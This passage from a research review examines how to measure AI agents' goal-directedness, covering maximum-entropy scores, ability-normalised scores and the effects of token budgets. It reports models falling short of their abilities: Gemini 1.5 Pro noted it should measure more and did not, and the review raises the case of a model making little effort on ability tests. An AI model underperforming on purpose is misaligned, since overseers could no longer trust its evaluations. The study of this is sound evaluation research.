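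MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the Boltzmann model's policy, and n_t is the number of actions available at step t. The logarithms are natural. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random model that fits the known facts. Among all policies with a given average utility, the Boltzmann policy is the most random, so using it as the model requires the fewest assumptions about the agent.

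The algorithm for a known utility function looks for the best β:

1. Start with any value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the value of each action, assuming that the agent will also make Boltzmann errors later.
3. Convert these values into probabilities, using the current β.
4. Compare the average utility of the real policy with that of the model. Raise β if the real policy earns more, and lower it if the real policy earns less.
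5. Repeat until the two match, then compute the score.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese. The mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

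The score adds up over decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. A mouse that makes ten separate choices of this kind and gets 80% of them right scores 1.9, while a perfect mouse that has to stop after two scores 1.4. A limit on the number of actions can therefore lower the score of an agent that makes no mistakes.

MacDermott and colleagues also measured policies in a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. Making the policies more random lowered their goal-directedness scores, and even a few random moves made a large difference. Optimal policies scored between 16.8 and 37.8, depending on how many squares counted as the goal. With 10% random moves, the score for the grid's own reward was 2.4. It was 0.2 with 50% random moves and close to zero with more than that.

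The Boltzmann model probably contributes to this steep drop. It assigns low probability to mistakes that greatly reduce reward, but a policy that moves at random 10% of the time is as likely to slip beside the cliff as anywhere else. Making those slips plausible requires a lower β, which worsens the model's predictions of the other moves.

### A full score for choosing the worse exit

MacDermott and colleagues did not test short-sighted agents, but we can apply their formula to the corridor agent. Suppose the agent values one exit at 4 and the other at 10, but always takes the exit worth 4 because it can't see far enough to find the better one. To keep the calculation simple, we can treat this as one choice between two exits.

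The formula allows β to be negative, which describes an agent that prefers worse outcomes. As β becomes more negative, the model predicts the worse exit with near certainty. For an agent that always takes that exit, the score approaches log 1 − log ½ = 0.69, the same as for the perfect mouse. The measure therefore gives the maximum score for pursuing a utility function to an agent that fails at it every time.

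MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that consistently fails gets the same score as one that consistently succeeds. They defend this on the grounds that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They also describe a signed variant, which is negative when a policy does worse than random choice. Random choice between the exits earns 7 on average and the agent earns 4, so its signed score is −0.69, the same as that of an agent trying to do as badly as possible.

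Restricting β to zero or positive values would not help, because the best prediction would then be a coin toss and the agent would score 0. The Boltzmann model can describe agents that are competent, random or perverse, but not one that wants the better exit and can't see it. A model that looks five steps ahead would predict the choice perfectly with the true values of 4 and 10, and the agent would score 0.69 for a better reason. However, a full search with the two values swapped would predict the choice just as well.

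A budget sweep could separate these explanations, but only if the observer scores each budget separately. Suppose the agent can look five steps ahead in half of its runs and six in the other half. It always takes the worse exit with five steps and the better exit with six. In the pooled runs, it takes each exit half the time, so no value of β predicts its choices better than a coin toss. The pooled score is 0, even though the agent's choice is completely predictable at each budget. Scoring the budgets separately gives a signed measure of −0.69 at five steps and 0.69 at six, which suggests a limit on planning.

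### When the observer doesn't know the goal

If the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a set of candidate utility functions. An agent can then easily seem to prefer an option that is only more convenient. In one version of the cliff grid, four squares were worth the same reward, and the optimal policy kept going to the nearest ones. It scored 18.9 for the true reward but 35.4 for a utility function fitted to its behaviour. The researchers explain that the policy also does well by a narrower goal that includes only the nearest squares, and that this goal fits the behaviour more closely because fewer policies do well by it.

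In a related theorem, MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for some utility function over the earlier outcome as for any over the later one. For example, if a mouse's final square determines whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will score at least as high for reaching certain squares as for getting cheese. This helps an observer who can't watch for long, but it also means that a high score for a nearby goal doesn't show that the agent plans no further ahead.

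The score also depends on which variables the observer measures. With a flexible enough set of utility functions over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence isn't necessarily a lack of goal-directedness.

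### Dividing performance by ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, start from a different definition. For them, goal-directedness is a model's tendency to use its available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. An agent that does its best with poor abilities should therefore get full marks. The score is

GD = (observed performance − chance) / (ability ceiling − chance)

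The ability ceiling is the best score that an agent with the same relevant abilities could get on the task, and chance is the score from random actions. Suppose chance is 10, the agent scores 14, its ability ceiling is 16 and a perfect score is 20. Its goal-directedness is (14 − 10)/(16 − 10) = 0.67. Using the perfect score in place of the ceiling would give (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.4, which would penalise the agent for lacking ability.

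Now suppose a token limit lowers the ceiling to 14. An agent that behaves the same way scores 4/4 = 1. If the researchers had tested its abilities without the limit, they would still have used 16 as the ceiling and reported 0.67. Someone reading that figure might blame the agent for not doing work that the token limit prevented.

Everitt and colleagues estimated the ceiling by breaking larger tasks into parts and testing each part alone. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. A reading of an 8 cm block was typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings would halve that error.

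The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task. In each, they added randomly drawn recorded errors to the true heights, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The average of these heights was the ceiling. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, and building those towers while the environment sometimes changed the model's action or showed it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

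Most of the eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested in March and April 2025 fell short of their ceiling on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

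In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, the maximum height of any block in the experiment. The towers it built were not the best possible.

The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was its only job, but it did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so it got a lower score. The ranking of models was fairly consistent across tasks and, except for the Gemini models, roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling.

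The researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in one version of the tower task, and told it that its answer didn't matter in another. The first message improved its performance and the second reduced it, but even with encouragement it stayed well below its ceiling.

### Whether a low score means low effort

Everitt and colleagues caution that they measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. A low score could therefore come from a learned tendency to limit thinking. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes the same cause for models that leave out parts of a request they could have completed. It suggests that developers penalised early models for long-windedness and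 may have overcorrected. Neither paper tested this by changing how a model was trained.

Another explanation is that models struggle to combine skills. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested models on multi-step problems and looked only at cases where they could do every step separately. The smallest Llama 3 model still failed to combine the steps in 72% of these cases, and the largest failed in 39%. Reasoning models with a budget of 2,000 reasoning tokens did better, but the gap did not always disappear. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, likewise concludes that skill at the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success on the whole task.

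Difficulty combining skills might explain GPT-4o's low building score, but it is a less natural explanation for the missing measurements. Measuring a block again requires no new skill, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it was needed. The drop in measurements is therefore better evidence of unused ability than the overall scores are.

The score can also be too high if a model makes little effort when tested on the parts, because the researchers will then set its ceiling too low. Suppose the model in the earlier example could have reached 18, but made so little effort on the ability test that its ceiling was set at 16. Its score would be 4/6 ≈ 0.67 instead of 4/8 = 0.5. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, which makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

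Newer models also fall short of what they can do on tasks taken separately. In Wang and colleagues' six-problem contests, the oracle is the best possible division of the budget, so it can serve as an ability ceiling that already accounts for the budget limit, although the contests weren't designed to measure goal-directedness. If chance performance is close to zero, then in mathematics at the 20% budget, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without tools would have a goal-directedness score of 2.34/3.94 = 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.8 with tools would score 1.

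The 0.59 is probably too low because the oracle uses hindsight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also may not have lacked motivation, since it did much better in programming when it had to try every problem once. A low score can therefore come from dividing the budget badly.

### Comparing behaviour with the agent's own map

An agent's mistake on the real task may be the right choice given its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues looked for such cases by reading the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigated grid mazes with the full map in its prompt.

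Arghal and colleagues first studied the model's behaviour. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They also placed a key in some grids with no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. About 97% of its moves were optimal for reaching the goal, but an observer who studied only the wrong moves might conclude that its goal was the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

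More reasoning didn't always help. In a version where fog hid distant squares, the model walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Raising its reasoning effort to "high" did not fix this. It reasoned mostly about the next step and hardly ever about its earlier moves. A budget sweep that showed no improvement here would be poor evidence that the model's behavior wasn't directed at the goal.

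For the main analysis, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity what each square contained. The classifier identified about 75% of squares correctly using activity from before the model reasoned about its move. The decoded maps were imprecise but usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best move on each decoded map. On average across grid types, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map.

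This is some evidence that many errors came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But in open areas two of the four directions are often equally good, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other runs would show how much of the 57.9% is coincidence.

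After the model had reasoned, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but a second decoder, which predicted the model's upcoming moves, improved. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning, and also did better on sequences of up to four moves. For longer sequences, it did better with the model's activity from before reasoning, though its accuracy was low. At five moves, it got the whole sequence right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

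In Arghal and colleagues' interpretation, reasoning shifts the model's internal activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move. That fits a task in which the model chooses one move at a time. The model can still refer to the maze, which remains in its prompt. But an observer who examined this activity only after reasoning might underestimate how far ahead the model had planned.

The classifier may also find information in places where the model does not use it. The researchers tried to change the model's moves by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. Replacing activity in a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. The evidence that decoded information guides behaviour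 is therefore weaker here than in the Sokoban network, where editing a decoded plan often changed the next move.

### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no score of this kind can be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score. The corridor agent's scores of 0.69, −0.69 and 0 illustrate this.

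One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is that behavioural measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. MEG gives both mice a score of 0, which they find unsatisfactory because it makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. But 0 is a reasonable score if MEG measures evidence of a goal, since the behaviour provides none.

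They accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory handle such cases by adjusting for ability. But if the agent can do no better than chance, the best score its abilities allow equals the chance score, and the formula becomes 0/0. The same happens when a budget is too small for the agent's abilities to matter. This is an extreme case of masking, and it is more honest to leave the score undefined than to report zero.

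Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain number of minutes. Time limits make this ambiguity unavoidable. If a model stops after 1,000 tokens with a mediocre answer, its score depends on which description of the goal the researcher chooses, because it has pursued "give the best answer" badly but may have pursued "give a decent answer quickly" perfectly.

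Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these measures become impractical when several agents respond to each other, because the best move for each depends on what it expects the others to do. They doubt that looking inside a system will solve the problem, since different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and found that classifiers given the networks' weights identified the task no better than chance.

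That experiment is a good reason not to expect goals to have the same internal signature in all networks. It is less relevant to studies like Arghal and colleagues', in which researchers read the activity of a single network while it worked on a known task. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, and they are open to using goal-directedness scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly. MacDermott and colleagues also present their score as dependent on the chosen variables, so the two sides disagree less than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests.

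### What a score should state about its budget

When a measure adjusts for ability, the most important detail is whether the ability tests had the same budget as the main task. Comparing the agent's performance with a ceiling measured under the same limit shows whether it used the ability available to it. If the ceiling was measured without the limit, any shortfall combines the effect of the limit with any lack of effort. Both comparisons can be useful.

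Researchers should also report the observed performance and the ceiling separately, because their ratio can be misleading. Suppose chance is 10 and an agent produces these results:

| Token budget | Ability ceiling | Observed performance | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 16 | 15 | 0.83 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 16 | 0.60 |

The agent performs better each time its budget grows, but its score falls because its ceiling rises faster than its performance. Someone who saw only the last column might think the extra computation had made the agent less goal-directed.

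A report should give both the budget the agent was allowed and the amount it used. Otherwise, a table with three nominal budgets could show the same condition three times, as it would have for GPT-5.1 in Kraishan's experiments. For a measure based on prediction, the report should also state which planner is assumed and how far ahead it looks, give a separate score for each budget, and say whether the score is signed.

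Finally, researchers should report how they treated runs that reached the limit. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but under a tight budget, excluding them could change the result. Suppose 24 of an agent's 30 runs finish with an average performance of 15, and the other six time out at the chance level of 10. With a ceiling of 16, the agent scores 0.83 if the researchers exclude the six runs and 0.67 if they count them.
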